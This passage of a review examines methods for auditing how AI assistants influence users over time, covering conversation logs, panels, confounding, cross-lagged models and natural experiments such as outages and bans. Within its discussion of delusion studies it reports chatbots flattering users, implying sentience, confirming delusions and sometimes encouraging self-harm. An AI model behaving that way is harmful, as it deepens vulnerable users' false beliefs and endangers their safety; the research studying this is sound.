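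Replays can also give inaccurate estimates of exposure. In tests on 100 opening messages, the assistant brought up basic income in 30 per cent of conversations when told to support it and 23 per cent when told to oppose it. The gap was wider in the first week of the trial, when 29 per cent of participants encountered the subject under the supportive instruction and 16 per cent did under the opposing one. The researchers concluded that the short test conversations had underestimated the difference.

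The counterfactual bots that copied real people's YouTube histories worked on a similar principle, but replaying a conversation is harder. A bot can keep watching the videos a person watched whatever YouTube recommends, because those videos still exist. In a conversation, each of the person's messages responds to the assistant's last reply. If a new version of the assistant recommends seeing a doctor where the old one offered sympathy, the person's next message may no longer make sense. Moore and colleagues avoided this by returning to the original transcript after every reply, so they could compare single replies but not how whole conversations would have developed.

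A hybrid audit could combine replays with a panel. Volunteers would answer regular surveys about their beliefs and donate their conversations. The auditor would load each person's history into one account and an equally long neutral history into another, ask both the same probe questions, and calculate:

personal slant = score with the person's history − score with the neutral history

This would show how much the assistant adapts its answers to each person, including the few for whom it adapts most. The auditor could also replay the histories on a new model before its release to find out which users would receive very different answers.

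To learn whether those answers change people, the auditor would also need to turn memory on for a random half of the panel and off for the rest. If slanted answers influence beliefs, the beliefs of the two halves should differ most among people with the highest predicted slant. If the difference were equally small at every level of predicted slant, in a panel large enough to detect a difference, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that this kind of slant matters much. If the difference grew with predicted slant, the auditor could use replays as an early warning of influence on similar users, at least until the assistant or how people used it changed substantially.

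## What conversation records can and cannot show

Auditors can use simulated users to find out what an assistant would write to someone who behaves in a given way. They need records of real use to learn what it has written to people and what those people wrote back. Some of these records are enormous, but what they can show about long-run influence depends on whether researchers sample conversations or people.

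### Why a sample of conversations cannot show a person changing

Many large studies compare random samples of conversations from different months, which can't show whether individual users have changed. Suppose an assistant has 100 users in January, who each have ten conversations a month, one of them about their feelings. By June another 100 people have joined, who also have ten conversations a month each, and three of those conversations are about their feelings. The share of conversations about feelings has doubled, from 100 in 1,000 to 400 in 2,000, although no user has changed. If the most attached users leave, the share can also fall while everyone who stays grows more attached.

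In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) drew two samples from Microsoft's Bing Copilot records for April to September 2024. One consisted of about 1,000 random conversations a day. The other contained the full six-month histories of 11,905 people. To represent heavy users well, it included about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and another 250 for 50 or more. The researchers left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months because they wanted histories that began with a person's first use.

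In the daily samples of Copilot conversations, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent, while more complex research rose from 12.7 to 19.2 per cent. Most of this trend came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones, rather than from people learning to use Copilot for harder tasks. Individual users changed little. Their sentences became only 6 to 10 per cent longer, for example, and the changes in the daily samples were about three times as large as those within individuals. Heavy users had also differed from light users from their first weeks, so a gap between the two groups is poor evidence that heavy use changed anyone.

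Outsiders often cannot make this check. WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, identifies people only by a hashed IP address, so several people who share a connection can appear as one user. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that its users were unusually proficient and that much of its later traffic was automated.

### From a chat history to a measure of change

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) sampled people instead. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete histories, containing 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. They recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online piecework, so the participants are not representative of their countries.

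The researchers had GPT-5-mini label each message a user had sent, with the five preceding turns as context. A message could be asking for information or advice, requesting a task, or "expressing", which meant sharing emotions, statements or reflections. Anything else went into a fourth category. Each conversation took the label that most of its user messages had. The researchers then put each person's conversations in order and calculated:

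change = expressing share in last three active months − expressing share in first three

If 1 of a woman's first 20 conversations was expressive and 5 of her last 25 were, the expressive share of her conversations rose from 5 to 20 per cent, a change of 15 percentage points. Each person counts once in the average, however much they chat. Among the 449 people with long enough histories, the average change was 13.7 points over a median of 20 months, and the share rose for 81 per cent of them.

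The size of this change depends on the labels, which were not very accurate. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. Only 35 per cent of the conversations that the model had called expressive were expressive in the researcher's view (the model's precision). The model found 78 per cent of those that the researcher considered expressive (its recall). These two figures allow a rough correction:

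true share ≈ labelled share × precision / recall

By the end of the period, the model was labelling about a fifth of conversations as expressive. If its error rates were the same then as in the check, the true share was about 9 per cent (20 × 0.35 / 0.78). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their figures as upper bounds.

The errors may also have affected the trend. Many of the disputed conversations combined personal details with a practical request, such as a list of symptoms followed by a question about a medicine. If people gradually learned to include more background, the share of conversations given the label would rise even if people were no more inclined to confide in ChatGPT than before.

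Because the comparison is within individuals, new users cannot explain the increase, but changes in the models could. ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family in those three years, and a more conversational model may have led people to disclose more. Users may also have learned that disclosure gets them better answers, and the researchers say that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

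The same problem affects a more worrying finding. Karnam and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed 825,000 interactions from 300 people who had obtained their records under European data protection law. Conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the model quadrupled, with most of the growth after the release of GPT-4o. That could mean people were becoming more deferential. But the count also depends on how often the model makes suggestions:

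suggestions followed = suggestions made × share followed

If a new model offers four times as many suggestions and people accept the same share as before, the number of accepted suggestions quadruples without any change in the users. An auditor should therefore report the number of suggestions offered and the share accepted separately.

### Emotional use among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

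A company can also link its records to surveys. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with researchers from the MIT Media Lab in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They studied Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT by voice. They defined "power users" as people who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The researchers followed these users' voice conversations from then on and compared these users with a random sample of voice users.

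To protect privacy, the researchers used a language model to answer up to 25 questions about each conversation, and nobody read the conversations themselves. Five questions were broad, such as whether the conversation suggested loneliness or dependence. The other 20 were about specific behaviour, such as whether ChatGPT had used a pet name. This produced about 36 million answers about more than 3 million conversations.

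A study of about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English found that emotional use was rare even in this group. For most signs of emotional use, the typical user never triggered the classifier or did so in less than 1 per cent of conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Because use was so uneven, an average over all 6,000 would describe almost none of them accurately.

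Phang and colleagues took everyone who used ChatGPT on at least 14 days of the three-month study and calculated what share of each day's conversations showed a given sign of emotional use. They fitted a straight line to each person's daily shares, so an upward slope meant increasingly emotional use. Most people's lines were flat or sloped down, while a small group's sloped up. This counts against a general drift towards emotional use over three months. However, people entered the study on a day of exceptional use, so some of the decline may be a return to normal. The researchers also had too little information to tell whether the people with upward slopes were responding to ChatGPT or to events in their lives.

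In November 2024, 4,076 people, 1,743 of them power users, answered a survey that popped up on the ChatGPT website. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. About 400 respondents had held enough conversations in English for the researchers to compare their answers with their conversations. Classifiers found that those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection towards it and sought its support more often, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting real differences between users. But the survey was voluntary, and because it ran only once, it cannot show whether anyone's view of ChatGPT had changed.

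The study also contains an unusually clear example of how logs can be misread. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text in the accompanying trial, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

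### What ordinary conversations contain

A sample of conversations is the right design for describing typical use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample from ChatGPT. The sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute, although OpenAI gives the total for the whole study as 1.5 million. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, and self-expression was a small share. Non-work use grew from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent. These figures help in deciding which subjects to audit, but they don't show whether any particular user's habits or beliefs changed.

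In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that might do harm. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely contains enough evidence to establish any of these, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for each, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

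| Type | What the conversation might lead to | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | False beliefs, for example if Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | Adopting Claude's moral verdicts in place of one's own | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | Letting Claude make decisions that depend on one's own values | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

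The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

These rates are less certain than they look. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A "severe" rating would pass even if the human had chosen "moderate". Even a small error rate can distort the count of something rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, the errors would make up 0.05 per cent of conversations, about two-thirds of the figure for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise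 rates.

Their evidence of a trend is weaker still. It comes from more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025. But as models improved, users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to disclose problems. The researchers could not determine whether the increase came from these shifts or from a change in Claude's behaviour.

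Users rated these conversations higher than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. A company therefore cannot rely on complaints to find such cases.

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so a rate of 0.076 per cent for severe conversations does not mean that 0.076 per cent of users are affected. If everyone has ten conversations a week and each severe conversation involves a different person, 0.76 per cent of users have one that week. If the people affected average five each, the share is only about 0.15 per cent. Analysing conversations separately can also miss problems that develop gradually. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation, and may become clear only over time.

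### Chat logs from people who had delusions

Researchers can instead start with people who came to harm and examine their past conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, one of whom died by suicide. Some logs came from respondents to a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

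The team, which included a psychiatrist, defined 28 kinds of message and used a Gemini model to identify them. The model detected delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of users' messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help 56.4 per cent of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9 per cent of the time.

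The model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 77.9 per cent of a test sample. Two researchers read every message it had flagged in the most serious categories. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as suicidal but only 82 of 133 as violent, so the automatic count of violent messages was more than 60 per cent too high. Companies that publish automatic counts of rare crises could make similar errors.

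These logs are the best available record of what happens in severe cases, and the failures to respond safely are serious whatever caused the delusions. But everyone in the sample had been harmed, and without logs from similar people who were not, nobody can tell whether the flattery was unusual. The researchers also say that many of the behaviours they counted occur in ordinary conversations.

Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, but this order of events doesn't establish what caused what. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues accept that either explanation is possible.

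*The Dynamics of Delusion* sets out a more radical alternative, in which the delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Contradicting a delusion often fails, so a reply that encouraged one may not have made it worse than another reply would have. To find out, an auditor would need to know how the delusion would have developed after a different reply, but a log contains only the reply the person received.

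Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that users and chatbots can amplify each other's beliefs, and that people with mental health conditions are probably at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated, which makes frequent or long chatbot use more likely. If so, the people most open to a chatbot's influence may have already been ill and may also use it heavily. A long log full of delusions could therefore reflect the chatbot's influence, an existing illness, or both.

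### What never reaches the log

A log omits beliefs that users never type, and it can include statements they do not mean, such as a declaration of love written as part of a story. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded 41 of 155 transcripts from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika because they consisted only of role-play. In the remaining 114, they found behaviour suggesting emotional overreliance in 63.2 per cent and evidence of harm in 10.5 per cent. This gap is a good reason to count reliance and harm separately, but it may be partly an artefact, because the researchers could find harms such as a damaged friendship only if the user wrote about them.

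Conversation records show little of what happens to users outside the chat. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when a user returned to the same conversation to express it, so they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Other records capture some cases. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

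A man who has written to ChatGPT about his loneliness every night for a year might stop because he has made friends, moved to Claude, or become too depressed to write. His ChatGPT history would be identical in all three cases. An auditor could combine his records from several products, but would still have to ask him why he stopped.

People who stop using an assistant also drop out of the estimates of change. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella required at least 30 conversations spread over a year or more, which excluded anyone who quit after a bad month. Their average therefore describes people who kept using ChatGPT and may have found it more helpful, or harder to give up, than those who left. Donated histories can also be very short. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, half of the 63 people whose files had usable dates had a history of about two hours or less.

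### Harms too rare for a trial to find

Despite these gaps, logs have one great advantage over randomized trials, which is their size. An average can hide a severely affected few, and a trial may not include any of them at all. Suppose prolonged use causes a serious breakdown in one user in 10,000. In a trial where 3,000 people use an assistant, which is large by the standards of this field, the number to expect is:

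expected cases = 3,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.3

The chance that such a trial would find no cases, even though the harm was real, is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74 per cent.

A trial with no cases does rule out high rates. The usual standard is to exclude any rate, p, at which a result of zero would occur less than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

The researchers could say that the harm probably affects fewer than one user in 1,000, but not that it affects fewer than one in 10,000. If half of the 3,000 were in a control group without the assistant, they could exclude only rates above one in 500. Among a billion users, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 people harmed. The small average effects in the trials of attachment and persuasion are therefore compatible with serious harm to many people, but they are not evidence of it.

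In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues would have flagged about 1,100 for severe reality distortion. That is enough for a company to study what the cases have in common, but it cannot tell from the logs how many of the users would have been just as deluded without Claude.

### What company estimates of distress mean

eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* summarizes estimates for ChatGPT users that OpenAI announced in October 2025. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages represent large numbers of people.

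| Sign in a user's conversations in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and difficult to detect and measure. The estimate also differs greatly depending on whether it counts users or messages. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes the company's estimate that 0.01 per cent of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, a seventh of the figure for users. Because these are weekly figures, they do not measure how many people are affected over a year. The same 560,000 people might show signs every week, or the people might be different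 each week.

None of these figures estimates how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some of the 560,000 were presumably ill before they used it, and others would have become ill that year anyway. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse and helped others to seek treatment. To estimate its influence, OpenAI would need to know how many people developed symptoms after they began using it, and how many similar people developed them without using it. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT, unlike illness, can only arise from using it, but that figure still does not show whether the attachment left people better or worse off.

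OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The improvement is worthwhile even if ChatGPT caused none of the users' distress, but the figure measures only what ChatGPT writes. If the share of users showing distress in their conversations also fell, that could mean that fewer people were in distress, or that people in distress had stopped telling ChatGPT about it.

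## Separating the assistant's effect from differences between users

Lonely people may talk to an assistant more than other people do. If so, heavy users will tend to fare worse even if the assistant has no effect on anyone.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people are lonely. Sixty per cent of the lonely people become heavy users of an assistant, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Over the next year, 30 per cent of the lonely people and 10 per cent of the others become depressed, regardless of how much they use the assistant.

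| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 300, of whom 90 become depressed | 200, of whom 60 become depressed |
| Not lonely | 100, of whom 10 become depressed | 400, of whom 40 become depressed |
| Everyone | 100 of 400 become depressed (25%) | 100 of 600 become depressed (16.7%) |

Depression is 50% more common among heavy users than light users, although the assistant did not cause the difference. The comparison is misleading because three-quarters of the heavy users are lonely, compared with a third of the light users.

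An auditor who knows which people are lonely can compare lonely heavy users with lonely light users. Thirty per cent of each group become depressed, so the false effect disappears. But this works only as well as the questionnaire that measures loneliness. If it puts one person in five in the wrong group, then among the people it classes as lonely, 28.5 per cent of heavy users and 23.3 per cent of light users become depressed. More than half of the original gap remains after the adjustment.

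Researchers can adjust for many traits at once by matching. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to compare people who used AI companions with people who did not. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to use a companion, based on how often they posted and how often they expressed depression, anxiety, loneliness and grief, then compared users and non-users with similar estimates. The method assumes that these traits capture every relevant difference. A man whose wife has just left him could be matched with a happily married man if neither has mentioned his marriage on Reddit.

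Adjusting for people's starting scores has limits too. Fang and colleagues made this adjustment in their four-week trial of ChatGPT, and heavier users still ended up lonelier. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* objects that a man who began with the maximum loneliness score of 32 and improved to 22 would still be lonelier than most people at the end. If he was also a heavy user, his use might look harmful. Adjusting for his first score should remove most, but not all, of this problem, because one questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. The paper favours analysing how much each person changed. That can mislead in the other direction, since people with extreme scores tend to move back towards the average anyway.

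### Which came first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries four times over twelve months to find out whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 completed all four and 466 completed three, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

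The link between isolation and chatbot use seemed to run both ways. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. But isolation was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

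In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains that she would expect a chatbot to have subtler effects on how isolated someone feels, not to reshape their whole self-image. This is plausible, but the results would look much the same if chatbots had no effect and the finding on isolation arose by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

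The survey also covered major life events. Breakups tended to lower people's sense of connection but did not lead to more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the link. Smaller troubles that the survey did not cover, such as a quarrel with a friend, could still explain it.

By contrast, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave survey, found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey. The measure may explain the different result, because feeling supported by a chatbot is partly a judgement that it has helped. However, perceived support also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

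### How cross-lagged models work

Researchers often analyse such surveys with a cross-lagged panel model. It predicts each outcome from earlier scores on both:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use

A matching equation predicts later use. If b is above zero, heavier users ended up lonelier than expected from their earlier loneliness, and researchers often take this as a sign that use caused loneliness.

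But b can be above zero when neither affects the other. Suppose some people are always rather lonely and always use an assistant a lot, perhaps because they live alone. Loneliness in one survey correlates at 0.7 with loneliness in the next, and use correlates with loneliness at 0.3, whether the scores come from the same survey or different ones. With all scores in standard deviations, the model gives:

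b = (0.3 − 0.7 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.10

The false effect is as large as the real effect Zhao and colleagues reported from their deactivation trial. It arises because one survey is an imperfect measure of how lonely someone usually is, and their use of the assistant gives further information about it.

Stable differences between people apparently often show up as causal effects in cross-lagged panel models. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables from a large long-running study and reached the conclusion in its title. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) recommends models that allow for stable differences between people.

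The best known of these is the random-intercept model. It splits each score into two parts:

score in one survey = the person's own average + the deviation in that survey

If a woman usually spends 30 minutes a day with an assistant but spent 50 this time, her deviation is +20 minutes. The model tests whether such deviations precede unusual loneliness in the same person (the within-person association). It separately estimates whether people who generally use assistants more are generally lonelier (the between-person association). *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this separation adjusts for every difference between people that stays constant and has a constant influence, including unmeasured differences.

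Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, applied the model to four surveys of 387 Chinese literature students over one academic year. When a student's confidence in their creative writing fell below its usual level, their reliance on AI for writing tended to rise by the next survey (coefficient −0.28). The path from reliance to lower confidence was much weaker (−0.09) and not statistically significant. But the study had only a 53 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so Du and Yu leave open whether reliance lowers confidence. The study is good evidence that reverse causation occurs, and that researchers who compare heavy and light users at one point in time could mistake it for harm.

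The random-intercept model still assumes that no third factor that changes over time affects both scores. A man who loses his job, for example, may both use an assistant more than usual and feel lonelier. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* notes that the model cannot account for such confounders and needs at least three waves of data. The surveys must also be far enough apart for an effect to appear, but not so far apart that it has faded.

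The model can also miss the long-run influence that an audit is meant to detect. If an assistant made someone lonelier two years ago and she has stayed that way, her loneliness is now part of her own average, so the model treats it as a stable trait and removes it. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports a related argument from defenders of the older model, that many psychological theories concern lasting differences between people.

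Rohrer and Murayama (2023) argue in *These are not the effects you are looking for* that separating within-person from between-person change is informative about causal effects but not decisive. A randomized experiment, for example, can establish an average effect by comparing different people, without tracking change within any of them.

### Two follow-ups after a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended later to use it more for companionship, to confide in it more and to keep using it. This suggests that attachment can deepen with use, but the heaviest initial users may already have been the most inclined to become attached.

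The evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The title describes sustained use as predicting lower well-being, but early use had no significant direct link with later well-being after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start and use at the end. They did find an indirect link of −0.03 SD. Heavy early users tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users in the later survey had lower well-being.

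That last step compares two answers from the same survey, so it cannot show which came first. The researchers measured time spent with other people only in the follow-up. Someone who became depressed during the year might have gone out less and turned to Character.AI more, which would produce the same pattern. Character.AI is also a companion, so the results may not apply to assistants.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a randomized experiment from 2024. In that experiment, 89 people talked to an assistant about social and emotional subjects, such as personal struggles, for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey.

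After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, Suh and colleagues found no lasting differences between the groups. This is reassuring only about large effects, because a study with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other can reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 SD or more, and the correction raises that threshold. Before correction, the people who had talked to an assistant about their feelings were lonelier, but one such result among several outcomes could easily be chance.

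The study's main finding is that people who were more motivated to use AI in 2024 reported more problematic use in 2025. Those with any wish to use it for escape or company scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale. But few people had serious problems, and only seven scored above the midpoint. The researchers measured problematic use only in 2025, so they can't tell whether it had increased or was already as high in 2024.

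They also found that using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than how often people used it. But they measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and most of their questions on problematic use came from a scale that also covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Some of the link may therefore come from asking about similar things twice.

### People who leave, and surveys that change those who stay

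In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 63 per cent of participants did not return, mostly because they had stopped using the recruitment website. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were less likely to return, with 37 per cent lower odds for each standard deviation of intensity. Happier people were also less likely to return. In the study by Suh and colleagues, 74 per cent of those who dropped out had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47 per cent of those who stayed. Both studies may therefore have lost many of the people an auditor would most want to follow.

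Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and includes it in the analysis. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had previously completed on the recruitment website. That is a sensible choice, but people who do a lot of online piecework may also be poorer or spend more time at home, and either could affect their well-being.

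Losing even a few participants can create an apparent trend. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports four years of interviews about AI in museums, during which the number of participants fell from 23 to 19. The only two collection researchers left, and one of them had strongly resisted AI. Their departure could make the group seem more favorable to AI over time even if nobody had changed their mind.

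The same study raises the possibility that the interviews themselves affected people. Someone who knows she will be asked about AI every year may pay more attention to it, or prepare a tidy story about how her views changed. In an audit of dependence, regular questions about losing control might prompt people to cut down. Auditors could check for this by surveying a random subset of the panel only at the beginning and end.

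### When the world and the product change

People's views also change because of events that affect everyone. If trust in doctors falls across the country during a health scandal, it will fall among users of assistants too. A panel made up only of users would record the fall but could not show what caused it. Similarly, if Akbulut and colleagues had tested only a personalized chatbot, they might have attributed the growth in closeness to personalization, even though closeness grew in every group.

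The assistant may also change. ChatGPT switched its default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, the month in which Suh and colleagues ran their follow-up. A participant who had just lost a familiar model might have answered questions about dependence differently a few weeks earlier. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's update records and could not tell whether product changes had affected their results. A randomized control group reduces much of this problem, because an update reaches both groups, but the estimate then covers more than one model.

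People who have never used an assistant could serve as a comparison group, but they are becoming harder to find. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI every day. Those who still avoid it probably differ from users in age, work or attitudes to technology. The shortage of non-users also makes it harder to run experiments that introduce people to AI, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

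### Changing use at random

A random encouragement design does not force anyone to use an assistant. Researchers might give a random half of light users a free subscription and then compare everyone in the two halves. Adjusting for compliance, as in the Facebook deactivation experiment, gives the effect on people who used the assistant because of the offer.

This assumes that the offer affects people only by changing how much they use the assistant. If it comes with weekly calls from a friendly researcher, the calls themselves might reduce loneliness. It also assumes that the offer does not make anyone use the assistant less. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) used the method at Alibaba, where customer service agents received access to an AI tool at random but did not always use it. Using the tool cut customer dissatisfaction by 5.4 percentage points, from 35 per cent, but had no detectable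 effect on how often customers came back within three days. People may likewise be satisfied with an assistant's help even if it does not solve their problem.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also assigned access at random. Some students could use ChatGPT in one learning session, but nobody could in the next. An audit of long-run influence could use the same design over months to find out which effects remain after people stop using the assistant.

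Researchers can also randomly assign the assistant's settings, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. This is usually the easiest design to run for a long time, because it doesn't require non-users and nobody has to give up their assistant. It assumes that people mostly keep to the version they receive. If people given a cold assistant go to another, warmer one for sympathy, the difference between the groups will understate the effect of warmth.

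The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment that assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a randomly chosen fellow student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A study that compared only two chatbots would have missed both results.

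Deactivation provides the missing comparison with life without an assistant. But an auditor who relies on it must assume that people who stop go back to how they would have been without the assistant, and the X experiment gives reason to doubt this. To apply the result to all users, the auditor must also assume that those who refuse to stop would respond the same way.

A deactivation study also needs a control group. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten knowledge workers in South Korea who relied on assistants went without them for four working days and wrote at least five diary entries a day. Such diaries can help an auditor decide which tasks and habits to ask about, but the auditor can't tell from them how much of what people felt was due to the missing assistant and how much to a difficult week.

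### Outages, bans and withdrawn models

Sometimes an event outside researchers' control changes access to an assistant. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to estimate how relying on it affects students' learning. If a student worked on a question from 9am to 11am and ChatGPT was down from 9.30 to 10, the researchers counted 30 minutes of outage for that question. They then compared work that outages had affected to different degrees.

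This assumes that outages are unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, which might not be true if ChatGPT tends to fail when many people are using it, for example just before exams. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, a study of investors, reduced a similar problem by comparing 21 full ChatGPT outages with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. Outages also affect people less if they can switch to another assistant. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) describes a rare exception on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had problems at once.

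Outages can show what people do when an assistant is suddenly unavailable, which is useful for studying dependence, but they are too short to show the effects of a year of use. Posted reactions are also a poor sample. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analysed Reddit discussions of the December 2024 ChatGPT outage, but people who calmly did something else had little reason to post.

A ban can last longer. Italy lost access to ChatGPT in April 2023, and researchers compared Italian software developers with developers elsewhere. The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

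effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally. *Beyond Code* (2025) found no significant overall effect on developers' output during its short study period. Both it and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) report that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

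Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Auditors can check only whether the trends were parallel before the event. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) made this check in a study of Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Before the tool was introduced, petitions in Australia and the other countries showed similar levels of AI use. If a company launched a memory feature country by country, an auditor could use the same design to test whether memory makes people more dependent.

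A ban on some users could also provide a comparison. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. An auditor could compare users just below and just above 18, assuming they are otherwise alike. Many people leave school or home at about that age, so it would be better to test whether the gap between the two groups changed after the ban. But a user three months short of 18 would regain access after three months, which limits the design to short-term effects. Some teenagers will also have lied about their age.

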